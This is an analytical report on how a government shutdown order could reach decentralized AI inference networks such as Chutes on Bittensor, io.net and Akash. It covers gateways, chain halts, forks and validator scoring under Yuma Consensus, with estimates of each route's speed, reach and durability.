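A miner could erase the Chutes installation, download a model from a public site, install SGLang normally and be answering prompts within hours. Chutes's developer tools include a test mode that runs a model on one machine and accepts requests directly, without a central server.

Copying the rest of the service would be harder. The code for the central servers and the miners is public, but Chutes keeps several of its checking programs closed-source. A replacement would also need working accounts, a payment system and a list of miners willing to join. Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who met a related problem on university supercomputers, point out that programs such as SGLang run a model efficiently but rely on separate software to find machines, distribute requests and detect failures. Chutes's central servers do that work for its miners.

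Customers would also have to find the anonymous miners. Chutes currently checks the software and the model on the miner's machine, so customers don't have to trust the miner. A customer who contacted a miner's server directly would have to do those checks or go without them.

Miners might not want the trouble of rebuilding the service. *How a Handful of Idealists Built the World's Largest Open-Source Inference Provider*, published by TAO Daily, says they range from individual enthusiasts to data centres that put GPUs on Chutes when no one else has rented them. A data centre would probably look for another tenant before trying to run its own inference business. It might find one quickly, since The TAO Daily reports that powerful GPUs have become scarce and that Chutes's stock has shrunk by about two-thirds since December 2025. The enthusiasts would have more reason to rebuild, but they have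 fewer machines.

So the miners could carry on, but probably few of Chutes's customers would follow them in the first days. This is a judgement about incentives, and it could be wrong if the outage is long.

Chutes's design is not unusual on Bittensor. On subnet 53, engy serves open-weight models from consumer graphics cards. A miner gets a key from the company, and the miner's program connects to the company's gateway and waits for work. The program has no address that customers can contact directly, so closing the gateway would leave engy's miners with nothing to connect to.

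### io.net and Akash

io.net is at least as exposed as Chutes, because the company runs both the ordering and the scheduling. If it complied with a shutdown order, nobody could rent a new machine. Customers who already had machines might keep using them for a while, but the company could end those rentals as well. Payments would still settle on Solana, which would be of little use to a customer with no machine. The machines' owners could look for customers elsewhere, but io.net's customer list, prices and scheduling would stay with the company.

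On Akash, prompts travel between a tenant's users and the provider's machine without passing through Akash's website. Many tenants rent servers through Akash Console, a web application that helps them write the order and accept a bid, but they can also do this with a command-line program that sends the transactions to the blockchain. The tenant then sends the job's instructions directly to the chosen provider, whose machine makes the software available at its own address.

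Closing the Console would therefore not affect most running models, and it would hardly affect people who already know the command-line program. It would stop some newcomers from getting started and inconvenience tenants who use it to top up the deposits that pay for their leases. Customers who pay the Console by card are more exposed, because the company manages a wallet for them.

Inference on Akash can still be interrupted. Each tenant who serves a model to the public runs a small gateway, and an authority could find its address and send an order to the person running it, but there are many such gateways. AkashML is the exception because it has a single gateway, which an order could close much as it could close Chutes's. AkashML's customers could still rent a server and run the same model themselves, although they chose AkashML to avoid that work.

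### Chutes's plan for several providers

In August 2026 Chutes proposed to end its dependence on a single company by making its own service one of several providers on a shared network (Khan 2026, *Last Week in Chutes*). The providers might be in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, for example. Each would follow its local law, and all would use the same miners' GPUs and the same encryption.

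Access to the GPUs would depend on conviction, a way of committing stake for a long time. Steeves presented it in April, after Covenant AI left Bittensor, according to TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction*. A subnet's owner locks up alpha for a fixed period to show confidence in the project, and others can lock up theirs in support. Under Chutes's plan, a provider that locked stake would be entitled to a proportional share of the network's computing capacity, which it could lend to someone else. The score on which this entitlement is based would build up over time and fall slowly.

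If the United States banned a model, the American provider would stop serving it and lend its share of the GPUs to a provider in a country where the model was still legal. Customers elsewhere could keep using the model on the same machines. This is the strongest answer so far to the claim that one letter could halt Chutes, because it would not require new miners or a service run in secret.

The plan has a legal weakness, because an order can cover more than a company's own sales. The June directive to Anthropic also covered foreign customers abroad. If an American provider received a similar order and then lent its GPUs to a Singaporean provider, knowing they would be used to serve the banned model, it might well be violating the order. The authority could also explicitly forbid the loan. If the governments of all three countries acted together, the American provider would have no one to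 lend its GPUs to.

Khan also does not say who would hold the technical controls, such as passphrases and signing keys, if providers shared computing capacity. At present Chutes's servers unlock the miners' disks, issue launch permits and sign the software. A second provider could not operate for long without Chutes unless it had those powers too or the network removed the need for them. If the American company kept the passphrases and signing keys, an order to that company could still affect the Singaporean service.

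Some of the parts exist. Conviction was running on Bittensor's main network by the end of May, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor This Week*, and the encrypted route dates from March. In August, Chutes was testing a way to calculate, on any ordinary computer, what a miner's machine should report when it passes attestation, which would help an independent provider check the machines itself. An earlier item on the engineers' list, a separate disk key for each machine, would make the system more robust but would not by itself change who holds the keys.

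No second provider has appeared. Posts on Chutes's main blog up to 4 November 2026 announce new models and the arrangement with SayGM, which leaves Chutes's servers in the path, but no independent company with its own route to the miners. Chutes publishes its weekly updates separately, so the lack of an announcement on the main blog is only weak evidence that no work is under way. The word "federation" can also mislead here, because Agar uses it for the way Chutes coordinates hundreds of separate server clusters, all of which are still controlled by its central servers.

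### Websites that closed while the system ran on

Cryptocurrency trading is a useful comparison because an exchange can be entirely separate from the website people use to reach it. Uniswap's trading rules run as programs on the Ethereum blockchain, while a company, Uniswap Labs, runs the exchange's best-known website. In July 2021 the company removed more than 100 tokens from the site, citing changes in regulation. People could still trade those tokens through other websites or by sending transactions directly to the programs. Uniswap Labs said the tokens had accounted for a very small share of trading, so the episode gives little indication of how many people would switch to those other routes.

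The website of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of crypto payments, went offline after the US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, found that the money flowing in fell by 68% over the following 30 days. Tornado Cash's programs kept running unchanged, but the sanctions also made it risky for Americans to use them by any route, so the loss of the website explains only part of the fall.

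Akash resembles Uniswap and Tornado Cash more closely than Chutes does. Ethereum's computers will run a Uniswap trade no matter which website it came from, and an Akash provider will accept a job from a tenant who has never opened the Console. A Chutes miner's software, however, rejects every call that Chutes has not signed, so those cases don't show that Chutes would survive the loss of its gateway.

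### Speed, reach and durability

The estimates below follow from how each service works, and not from a recorded shutdown.

| What the order closes | Speed | Reach | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes's central servers, with the company's cooperation | Minutes | All inference through Chutes, or one chosen model in its catalogue | As long as the company complies and no second provider opens |
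| Chutes's domain name, against its will | Hours | Customers who have not learned the new address | Probably days |
| One reseller, such as OpenRouter | Minutes | That reseller's customers | Until they open an account with Chutes |
| io.net's platform | Minutes for new orders | Nearly all rentals, once the company ends existing ones | As long as the company complies |
| Akash Console | Minutes | Some new tenants and those who pay by card | Until tenants learn another way in |
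| AkashML's gateway | Minutes | All AkashML customers | Until they rent servers themselves or change supplier |

The speeds don't include the time an authority takes to find the right company and persuade it to obey. That could take much longer with Chutes's pseudonymous contributors than it did with Anthropic.

Chutes works with the same client software as many of its competitors, so a customer who loses access can switch to another supplier of the same model by changing an address and a key, often within minutes. OpenRouter can redirect requests to another supplier without the customer doing anything. An order to Chutes alone could therefore stop all of its inference but hardly reduce worldwide use of the model.

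A second provider would change how long a shutdown's effect lasts much more than how quickly it starts. At the working figure of 50 billion text tokens a day, Chutes would normally serve 1,500 billion during a 30-day order. Without a second provider, if somebody needs ten days to build a replacement and half the customers then move to it, the order prevents 500 billion tokens in the first ten days and another 500 billion in the next twenty, or two-thirds of the total. If a second provider is already running and 90% of customers move to it after one day, the order prevents 50 billion tokens on the first day and 5 billion on each of the other 29, a total of 195 billion, or 13%. Both calculations count only this network's own volume. The share of customers who move is a guess, and it matters more than the number of spare machines.

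Open entry for miners does very little today to counter the closing of a gateway. If a thousand new miners registered for subnet 64 the day after its gateway closed, none would receive a prompt, because the central servers issue their launch permits and forward their work. New miners would help only if somebody first opened another gateway that could use them. Open entry is more useful on Akash, where a tenant with the command-line program can reach a new provider directly as soon as it bids.

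Letting anyone run a gateway would matter more. A new company is free to recruit miners and sell inference, and the August plan would make that much easier by letting it use machines that are already running. So far, though, only one company can send work to Chutes's miners.

Chutes could settle most of this with a planned test in which it switches off its central servers for 24 hours, including those that release passphrases and launch permits, while miners restart some machines. If a second provider were still answering prompts on the same machines at the end of the day, an order to Chutes alone would no longer be enough to stop the network. If every request failed, closing the gateway would remain the most effective way to shut down Chutes, however many miners had joined.

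## Halting the blockchain

Even if several companies sold access to Chutes's miners, one ledger would still handle all the miners' pay. If the chain validators who maintain it stopped working, nobody could transfer TAO, register a new miner or receive emissions. Bittensor's developers froze the chain in July 2024 to stop a theft, so a halt is possible. But prompts and answers never pass through the ledger, so a halt would affect inference only indirectly.

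### Who produces Bittensor's blocks

Bittensor uses proof of authority, in which only computers on an approved list can add to the ledger. With Bitcoin's proof of work, anyone can produce a block at any time by solving a hard enough computational puzzle, according to the documentation of Substrate, the toolkit behind Bittensor's chain.

Bittensor splits the chain validators' work between two programs, Aura and GRANDPA. Aura produces the blocks. It cuts time into slots, which last 12 seconds on Bittensor, and the validators take turns producing a block. To find whose turn it is, Aura divides the slot's number by the number of validators and uses the remainder, according to the programming documentation site Docs.rs. With 20 validators, slot 43 leaves a remainder of 3, so it belongs to validator number 3.

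GRANDPA makes blocks final, which means the chain will not replace them later. Validators vote for the version of the ledger they consider best, and a block becomes final once more than two-thirds of the voting weight supports it.

The number of chain validators can change, and Bittensor's *Runtime Calls* lists a query that returns the current set. If there are 20 with equal weight, 14 must agree to finalize a block, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. If seven go offline, the remaining 13 cannot finalize new blocks.

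Blocks would keep appearing, though, because Aura does not wait for the finality vote. The 13 remaining validators would fill 13 of the 20 slots in every four minutes. Miners' payouts, which come every 360 blocks, would arrive about every 111 minutes instead of every 72. An exchange that credits deposits only after finality would have to wait until the missing validators came back. The backlog could then clear quickly, since a vote for one block also counts for all the blocks before it.

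The two-thirds rule protects a chain whose validators are independent of one another. Bittensor's are not, because the Rao Foundation operates all of them, according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*. A government could order that one organisation to switch off all 20 machines, instead of having to persuade seven separate operators. Spreading the machines over many data centres would help in a power cut but not against an order to their owner. Bittensor's roadmap of February 2026 also puts a single organisation in direct control of block production, but names the Opentensor Foundation, so the job may have changed hands that year.

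### Pausing the chain with the sudo key

The Triumvirate can stop transactions without touching the machines. Its sudo key is an account that needs two of three signatures, and Blockworks describes it as the only way to pause or upgrade the chain. The signers are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. Token holders cannot vote to overrule them.

Bittensor's *Subtensor Pallets and Extrinsics* lists one command that forces the Subtensor blockchain into safe mode and another that forces it out. In safe mode, a chain keeps producing blocks but rejects every transaction outside a list of exemptions, according to Docs.rs' *pallet-safe-mode 15.0.0*. Safe mode ends automatically at a preset block unless someone extends it. At 12 seconds a block, a one-day pause lasts 7,200 blocks.

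Anyone who wanted a long halt would have to plan for that expiry. If the keyholders obeyed one order and then became unreachable, the chain would resume on its own, but machines that the Rao Foundation had switched off would stay off.

The Rao Foundation, which runs the chain validators, and the holders of the sudo key could each obstruct a shutdown by the other. The sudo key can replace the validators, so if the foundation warned the keyholders that it was about to obey a shutdown order, they could first hand block production to somebody else. They would have to do so before every machine was off, because their command takes effect only when it enters a block. If the keyholders obeyed an order and the foundation did not, the foundation could leave the pause command out of its blocks. A government that wanted to be sure of halting the chain would serve its order on both.

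The same list contains narrower commands to switch a single subnet's emissions on or off, close a subnet to new registrations, and dissolve a subnet with what appears to be administrative authority. A government that objected only to Chutes could ask for any of these without affecting payments to other subnets. Bittensor's supporters have discussed letting the Triumvirate dissolve subnets in extreme cases, which would need little new code because the dissolve command already exists.

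Throwing away the sudo key, the last step in Steeves's roadmap, would take one more command on the list. It would end the keyholders' power to pause the chain, but the same operators would still run the machines that produce blocks. To prevent a single organisation from halting the chain, Bittensor would also have to change how it chooses chain validators.

### Two plans that have not taken effect

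The developers intend to replace proof of authority with nominated proof of stake, in which token holders back candidates and the chain picks its validators from those with enough support. Bittensor's roadmap listed two obstacles in February 2026. The first is that the chain hides pending transactions from traders who would exploit them, using a single encryption key held by the validator producing the block. This works when one trusted operator runs the validators, but not when strangers do. The second is that the developers had not settled the new validators' pay, which they expected to cover little more than costs at first. Low pay might attract only a small group of enthusiasts, who would be easier to find than a larger group.

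The other plan is the new governance system, with its seven-day Triumvirate vote and panel of 32 reviewers. Its design has changed during 2026 in ways that affect a forced halt. In the February draft, the reviewers sat in two groups of 16, and each vote against a proposal doubled its delay from a base of one hour. Five votes against in one group meant a delay of 32 hours, and eight meant more than ten days. Bittensor's August version caps the delay at two days. The February draft also let each group replace one Triumvirate member every six months, so reviewers would have had a slow way to remove a keyholder who obeyed a government. The August version leaves those appointments to root governance.

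Neither plan has gone live. A copy of Bittensor's *Releases* from 11 November 2026 describes the network's upgrades through October and the ones due next, and it includes neither nominated proof of stake nor the new governance. An upcoming change called Null Consensus alters how the chain pays subnet participants, not who produces blocks.

Once the process takes effect, it would slow the Triumvirate's response even to its own emergencies, such as a theft, unless the developers exempt safe mode. A pause that two signers can order today would take at least a day, or however long it takes to collect 24 favourable votes.

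### The halt of July 2024

On 2 July 2024 a thief who had stolen keys through a malicious software package emptied a number of Bittensor wallets, taking about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The Opentensor Foundation published a timeline, which The Block reported in *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). Manifold published another in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024). The company had helped close the thief's way out, a bridge that converts TAO into a token on Ethereum. All times are UTC.

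| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 19:06 | The thief starts moving TAO out of victims' wallets | The Block |
| 19:15 | Large validators lose TAO, in two consecutive blocks | Manifold |
| 19:20 | The thief starts using the bridge; the first 3,000 TAO get across | Manifold |
| 19:26 | The foundation notices an unusual volume of transfers | The Block |
| 19:27 | Others warn Manifold of the theft | Manifold |
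| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge, which traps another 10,000 TAO that the thief sends afterwards | Manifold |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the chain validators behind a firewall, in "safe mode" | The Block |
| 20:08 | Manifold's staff join the foundation's emergency team | Manifold |

By this account, the foundation halted transactions 35 minutes after the theft began and 15 minutes after noticing it. A bridge run by other people closed ten minutes before the halt, four minutes after Manifold heard the news.

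Other evidence suggests that block production ended later. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024) reported at 02:47 UTC on 3 July that a block explorer, a website that displays the ledger, showed its last block about three hours earlier, shortly before midnight. The Block's second article, from 11:28 on 4 July, put the last finalized transaction about 35 hours earlier, at around half past midnight on 3 July. Both figures are rounded, but both times are more than four hours after 19:41.

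Safe mode could explain part of the difference. If "safe mode" in 2024 meant what it means in today's software, the foundation blocked users' transactions at 19:41, while the chain kept producing blocks containing only a few routine entries such as the time. Something else, perhaps a shutdown of the machines, would then have stopped the blocks around midnight. A Discord message under Steeves's online name fits this sequence. It described an attack "over the last 3 hours", which would date it to about 22:00, and added that the team had "recently fully halted" transactions.

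The firewall was meant to stop other computers from connecting to the chain, so an explorer could instead have lost its connection around midnight while the validators went on adding blocks among themselves. The explorer's figures don't show which happened, but they make it uncertain that everything stopped at 19:41.

The halt lasted at least two days. Bittensor's co-founder Ala Shaabana confirmed that the chain was in safe mode, and the project announced a pause of at least 24 hours, according to Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack*. On 4 July the foundation was still reviewing its code and planned to resume normal operations gradually. ChainCatcher (2024) reported on the morning of 5 July that the team was still working to restore the chain. These reports were all published before the chain resumed, so they don't give an end date.

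Protos compares Bittensor's halt to an earlier one in October 2022, when BNB Chain's validators paused their network after a $600 million theft and kept $430 million of it from leaving. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* criticized Bittensor's decision as unilateral and contrasted it with the project's claim that no single entity is in charge. Supporters responded that the halt protected users' money, according to CryptoSlate's *Bittensor proposes burning 10% supply to stabilize TAO following $8 million exploit*.

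In 2024 the foundation halted the chain to stop a theft from its own community. It needed nobody's permission, and many holders were glad it acted. It is less clear whether the foundation would act as quickly under a government order. Its staff would have reasons to delay an order that cut off miners' pay, and lawyers to help them.

### What stops when the ledger stops

"Halting the chain" can mean three different things on Bittensor, and their effects on miners differ a good deal.

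| Kind of halt | Blocks | Transfers and new registrations | Emissions | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third of the voting weight offline | Continue, more slowly | Enter blocks but do not become final | Continue, more slowly | The missing validators return |
| Safe mode | Continue | Stop, unless exempt | Probably continue | A preset block, or an exit command |
| All chain validators offline | Stop | Stop | Stop | Their operator restarts them |

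In safe mode, the emissions column depends on which transactions are exempt. Safe mode can reject transfers, registrations and scores because users submit them as transactions, but the chain creates emissions itself with each block. If scores were exempt, subnet validators could keep scoring miners as usual. Otherwise, the chain would have to rely on old scores, and a miner who had stopped serving models might keep earning for a while. Either way, miners would accumulate alpha that they could not sell, because selling also takes a transaction.

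If every chain validator went offline, emissions would stop. In August, the miners on Targon shared about $2,900 per payout. At that rate, they would lose about $116,000 in total over a two-day halt, which would cover 40 payouts. The chain pays by the block, so restarting it would not make up the missed payouts.

Customers would notice much less. Chutes takes credit cards, so most people could still pay, but not those who use TAO. A developer without an account might have trouble opening one through the command-line tools, which require a Bittensor wallet. New miners could not register, and a miner who changed machines could not publish the new address on the chain. Software that had already stored miners' addresses could keep sending prompts to every miner that had not moved.

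The Block, Protos and Manifold wrote about wallets, transfers and the price of TAO during the 2024 halt, so it remains uncertain whether subnets' models were still answering. Even a good record from that week would be weak evidence about Chutes, which opened five months later. Chutes's miners apparently could keep working for some time if the chain halted today, since the company's own servers pass prompts to them. Those servers may check the chain to see which miners are registered. If so, they would have to work from their last copy of the list, and a service written to refuse unregistered miners might fail unexpectedly.

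OpenRouter's daily traffic counts for Chutes would show whether the network keeps serving inference the next time the chain stops for more than a few hours. If traffic held steady while transfers were frozen, the blockchain would be a poor target for an emergency order.

### Akash's validators and Solana's outages

Akash has about 100 chain validators, which are separate businesses and individuals. It uses proof of stake, so votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them. A new block needs about two-thirds of the stake, so a group with more than a third can stop the chain by going offline. Stellar's *Who really controls your blockchain?* shows that the number of computers does not matter, using the example of one validator that holds $70 of a network's $100 in stake and can approve a block even if a thousand small validators oppose it. By the same arithmetic, a validator with $34 could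 stop that network alone, because the others would have only $66.

If Akash's 100 validators had equal stakes, 34 would have to stop to halt the chain. If the five largest held 7% each, those five would be enough, with 35% of the stake between them. Anyone planning a halt would first check the current stakes, because the number of validators needed could change within weeks as holders moved their tokens.

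Token holders tend to move their stake to the largest or cheapest validators. In *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain computers, one operator complained that most stakers look at fees and ignore governance. The operator recalled that the Terra network had run a programme that directed stake away from validators that already had a lot. Some large validators there would otherwise have reached 10% or 15% of the stake. The operator also said that one to three people typically control a validator, so perhaps a dozen people could stop a network in which four validators each held 10%.

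If the Akash blockchain halted, the network could not take new jobs, because the chain has to record each lease. Models already running would mostly be unaffected, because users send prompts directly to the provider's machine. Providers could not collect their earnings, and tenants could not top up their deposits. A provider would have to decide whether to keep serving a tenant whose deposit looked close to running out.

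io.net settles on Solana, which has stopped several times without any government asking. Rowe (2024), in *Solana’s latest outage incites fresh centralization criticism*, described a blackout of 18 hours in September 2021 and 14 outages in 2022 that added up to four days, 12 hours and 21 minutes. That is an average of just under eight hours each. Congestion and software bugs caused them. In February 2024 the network was down for another five hours, until a restart brought it back.

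A large proof-of-stake network can stop completely and restart within hours if its validators want it to, as Solana has done. To keep Solana down, a government order would have to deter validators from restarting it, or at least keep more than a third of the stake offline. A halt would also freeze all other activity on Solana, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Halting Solana to shut down io.net would be pointless, because a halt would delay payments while the machines kept running, and the company can stop the rentals itself.

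Solana's validator group may also be shrinking. EconoTimes' *Layer33 Asks Solana Foundation to Pause Weekly Validator Exit Batches* reported that in November 2026 the group Layer33 asked the foundation to pause the weekly exits of validators from its stake-lending programme, which has more than 10 million SOL, Solana's token, on loan. Losing small validators would hardly change how many large ones it takes to stop the chain. Akash will depend on the same validators if its marketplace moves to Solana.

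### Restarting the ledger without its keepers

Supporters of Bittensor could reply that its users would restart the ledger themselves. They already have much of what they would need. The code's open licence lets anybody copy it, and people outside the approved group already run computers that check the whole chain, which would preserve balances, stakes and registrations up to the last block. The setup instructions for Subtensor cover ordinary Linux and macOS machines.

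Volunteers could not restart the stopped network by adding more computers, because every computer on the network rejects a block unless an approved validator signed it. Changing the list of approved validators takes a sudo command, which must be included in a block that only an approved validator can produce. A thousand volunteers could therefore each hold a copy of the ledger, but none could add to it. On Bitcoin, the same volunteers could start solving puzzles and add the next block themselves.

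A fork gets around this by starting a new chain with a new list. The starting configuration for a private test copy of Subtensor names the chain validators and the holder of the sudo key, and the organisers of a fork would name their own. They would also have to agree on the block to restart from, which could be a problem if the last few blocks before the halt were not final.

Miners and subnet validators would then have to connect their software to the new chain. Subnet owners such as Chutes would have to decide which chain's scores and payments to recognise. Wallet makers would have to support the new chain. Much Bittensor software reaches the chain through servers at the Opentensor Foundation's web address, so users would need new settings. No vote would bind any of these groups, and each would probably decide after guessing what the others were going to do.

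Exchanges would matter most for miners' income. Every holder would have the same balance on the old and new chains, but the new coins would be a separate asset with no price until someone was willing to buy them. Miners with monthly hardware bills would find it hard to switch to a chain whose coins nobody traded yet. If the government that ordered the halt also warned exchanges against listing the new coins, their price might stay close to zero.

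The fork would also need operators, and the government could look for them next. If one group ran all the new machines, the fork would have the same weakness as the original chain. The organisers could instead choose 20 operators in 20 countries, with equal weight. The two-thirds rule would then begin to protect the ledger, because an opponent would have to reach seven operators to stop finality and all 20 to stop the blocks. Finding 20 operators they could trust would take longer than setting up one server room.

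Any estimate of how long a fork would take is a guess. The foundation needed more than two days to bring its chain back in 2024, but it spent that time reviewing code and protecting wallets, which a fork's organisers might skip. An uncontested fork with a few willing operators could probably be running within a week. Exchanges, wallets and the larger subnets could take months to follow, or might never do so.

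### How much inference a halt would stop

The Rao Foundation could halt Bittensor's ledger in minutes by switching off its machines, and two keyholders could approve safe mode about as fast. Persuading the foundation or the keyholders would take longer, especially if their lawyers resisted. Halting Akash's ledger would take longer still, since an authority would have to persuade several operators in several countries, each of whom could appeal.

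On the day of the halt, Chutes could still serve nearly all of its usual traffic, so the halt would do almost nothing for a government that wanted a dangerous model off the network that evening. The effect would grow as miners gave up and left. Suppose Chutes serves 50 billion text tokens a day and every chain validator is offline for ten days. If nobody leaves for three days and traffic then falls by another tenth of its normal level each day, the halt prevents 140 billion text tokens, or 28% of the total. If every miner leaves after the first day, it prevents 450 billion, or 90%. Closing the gateway for the same ten days would prevent all 500 billion.

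Miners could fall anywhere in that range. Data centres could rent their GPUs to other customers, so they would probably leave early. Miners who already own their hardware and expect TAO to recover might wait for weeks. Chutes could pay miners in dollars from its own revenue, but its reported figures suggest this would replace only about 6% to 14% of what the subnet was drawing from emissions. That might keep a few miners, but not most of them.

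The halt would last as long as the people who control the blockchain complied. They would have to renew it if they used safe mode, but would not need to do anything more if they had switched off the machines. If they complied for months, Bittensor's miners could earn from emissions again only on a fork whose tokens somebody was willing to buy. New miners could not shorten the halt because they could not register.

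Halting the whole chain would also harm people the order was not aimed at. All the other subnets would lose their income, including the ones that fold proteins, and holders could not move billions of dollars' worth of TAO. A government with the keyholders' cooperation would have little reason to do this instead of using the command that switches off one subnet's emissions. A government would be more likely to halt the chain if it wanted to stop Bittensor altogether, or if it could reach the Rao Foundation's machines but not the people with the sudo key.

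## Subnet validators who decide which operators are paid

A government could cut off miners' pay through a subnet's validators, whose scores decide what each miner earns, without halting Bittensor's whole ledger. If validators with more than half of the subnet's stake gave a miner a score of zero, that miner would earn nothing at the next payout, while everyone else's pay continued. The chain validators would only record the result.

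### How Yuma Consensus turns scores into pay

The quality of a model's answer is harder to measure than gigabytes of storage, so Bittensor relies on validators' opinions. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the method of the same name that combines them. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. To limit how much validators can overrate miners they own, the chain finds the highest score for each miner that validators with at least half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level.

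For a given miner, let W be the score a validator gives it and S be that validator's share of the stake. The threshold, κ, is normally 0.5.

- C = the largest score w for which validators with W ≥ w hold at least κ of the stake
- R = the sum, over all validators, of S × min(W, C)
- the miner's share of miners' pay = R ÷ the total of R for all miners

Suppose five validators hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the stake, and five miners do equally good work. Every validator would normally score each miner 0.2. One miner then starts serving a forbidden model. Validators who refuse to pay it score it zero and give the other four miners 0.25 each.

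| Validators who refuse | Stake still backing the miner | C for the miner | Its share of miners' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.2 | 14.9% |
| 25% and 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 12.1% |
| 30% and 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 30% and 25% | 45% | 0 | 0 |

If only the largest validator refuses, the miner's R is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. The other four miners each have an R of 0.2, because the chain cuts the refusing validator's score of 0.25 for them back to 0.2. The miner's share of the pay falls to 0.14/0.94, about a quarter less than before. If the two largest refuse, only 45% of the stake backs a score of 0.2, so the highest score that half the stake supports is zero. The chain then cuts the other three validators' scores for the miner to zero, and its pay goes to its four competitors.

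This works only if the refusing validators keep scoring, because the formula counts only active stake. If the two largest validators shut down in response to an order, the other three would hold all the active stake once the chain stopped counting those two, and the miner would get its full 20%. A cautious legal department might well choose to shut down, so the wording of the order would matter.

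The method also affects what validators earn. A validator builds up a bond on each miner it scores, which entitles it to a share of that miner's pay. Bonds on an unpaid miner yield nothing. If the two largest validators refuse to support a miner, the three that keep supporting it eventually receive 39.6% of the validators' pay, although they hold 45% of the stake. In the usual version of the method, each payout round replaces a tenth of the old bond, so most of that loss arrives within about a day. A validator that refuses alone also loses pay. The one with 30% of the stake would end up with 25.5% to 29.7% of validators' pay, depending on how heavily the subnet penalizes scores above the consensus.

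The first validator to obey an order has an incentive to reverse course until others holding enough stake also obey, at which point the holdouts have an incentive to comply. An authority would therefore do better to approach several validators on the same day than one at a time.

Bittensor's developers designed these penalties against a dishonest minority. They tested the method on simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, in which a minority overrated its own miners. Honest validators with 70% of the stake kept their share if their miners deserved more than 75% of the rewards. The simulations assume that the majority is honest. The formula gives a majority that scores a miner zero on a government's order the same power as one that does so because it thinks the miner's work is bad.

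### How few validators make a majority

The largest study of Bittensor's stake is by Lui and Sun, whose employer, FLock.io, might benefit if Bittensor looked weak. They collected 6,664,830 daily records of wallets' stake, rewards and performance scores on all 64 subnets from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated how much of the stake the richest 1% of wallets held and what fraction of wallets would need to act together to control 51% of it.

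In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Their share ranged from 38% to nearly 100%, and was below half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. In mid-sized subnets, a majority typically took 1% to 2% of wallets.

These percentages make the concentration look somewhat worse than it is. Most wallets belong to miners, who need little stake, so a small group of validators will hold nearly all of it on any subnet. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The study also reports subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but a subnet has at most 256 places at a time, so those totals must include people who had left, and 1% of 10,000 wallets is 100. The study's daily snapshots are a better guide. They also show about 1% to 2% of wallets holding a majority of the stake,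 which is roughly three to five wallets on a full subnet.

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which would raise the required coalition to about 20% of wallets, or around 50 on a full subnet. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among many wallets, so the number of people needed might rise much less.

The data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, a change Lui and Sun expected to affect concentration. Voting weight on a subnet now combines alpha staked on that subnet with TAO staked on the root network, which counts on every subnet at a discount.

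In a September 2026 listing of one subnet on the Bittensor data site taostats, *Subnet Metagraph*, each root TAO counted as 0.18 alpha. The largest validator had 1.42 million alpha behind it, plus 3.15 million root TAO that counted as another 0.57 million alpha. This gave it about 60% of the subnet's voting weight, enough to end any miner's pay by itself. The second-largest had about 27%. Both validators list the same internet address, so one operator may run them both and control about 87% of the vote.

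One subnet can't represent all of them, and the split on Chutes may be quite different. Still, subnets tend to have few validators. Three taostats subnet listings appear to show nine, six and four validators, although the rules allow up to 64.

The root network gives some operators influence on every subnet at once. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that it held 5.44 million TAO, or 73% of all staked TAO, in July 2026. The paper announces an upgrade meant partly to break up what it calls monopolies among root validators, and acknowledges that "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds." On the subnet in the September listing, root TAO supplied about 29% of the voting weight. On a newer subnet with less than about a million alpha staked, it would supply more than half, and the same large validators could decide which miners earn anything.

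Yellow's *Bittensor’s Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?*, from April 2026, claims that the top 64 validators control the entire flow of emissions across all subnets. That arrangement resembles the voting rule Bittensor dropped in February 2025. Validators' scores now decide only how pay is divided within a subnet.

### Validators that a government can find

Several large validators are ordinary companies. xTAO is listed on Canada's TSX Venture Exchange and headquartered in the Cayman Islands. It says it runs one of Bittensor's top validators, and its press releases include its chief executive's name and phone number.

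FlowSniper's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026) examined the 25 largest commercial root validators by number of delegators. They include Kraken, the American cryptocurrency exchange; Yuma, the Digital Currency Group company that shares its name with the consensus method; the Opentensor Foundation; and taostats, which belongs to T34 Corporation. Only three of the 25 appear as bare wallet addresses. Some of the others use brand names, such as Tatsu or tao5, that don't identify a legal owner, so an investigator would need other sources to find out who owns them.

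Each of these operators validates nearly every subnet. Kraken validates 123 and Yuma 127, so one letter to either could affect the miners serving a model on almost any subnet. However, FlowSniper ranked validators by what their delegators earned, so its finding that four validators come first on 91% of subnets doesn't mean that those four hold 91% of the stake or could form a majority. The list also leaves out operators that validate only their own subnet, and some of those may hold the most stake there.

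A government could also approach the people who delegate stake to validators. A validator's voting power includes stake that others have delegated to it, according to Learn Bittensor's *Staking/Delegation Overview*, and whoever holds the tokens chooses the validator. Funds and custodians make that choice for many investors at once. The TAO Daily reported in June 2026 that a staked TAO fund from Safello, a Swedish crypto company, had begun trading in euros on Euronext Paris. TAO Synergies (2026), a Nasdaq-listed company built around Bittensor, could be another target if it stakes tokens, even if it runs no validator. An order could require such firms to delegate only to validators that refuse to pay for the forbidden model.

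The share of the stake on Chutes held by companies like these is unknown. The subnet's owner may hold much of it, since it can stake its share of each payout. If the owner and a few anonymous operators held more than half, every listed company on the subnet could obey a shutdown order and the miners would still be paid, though less.

### Delegators who move their stake

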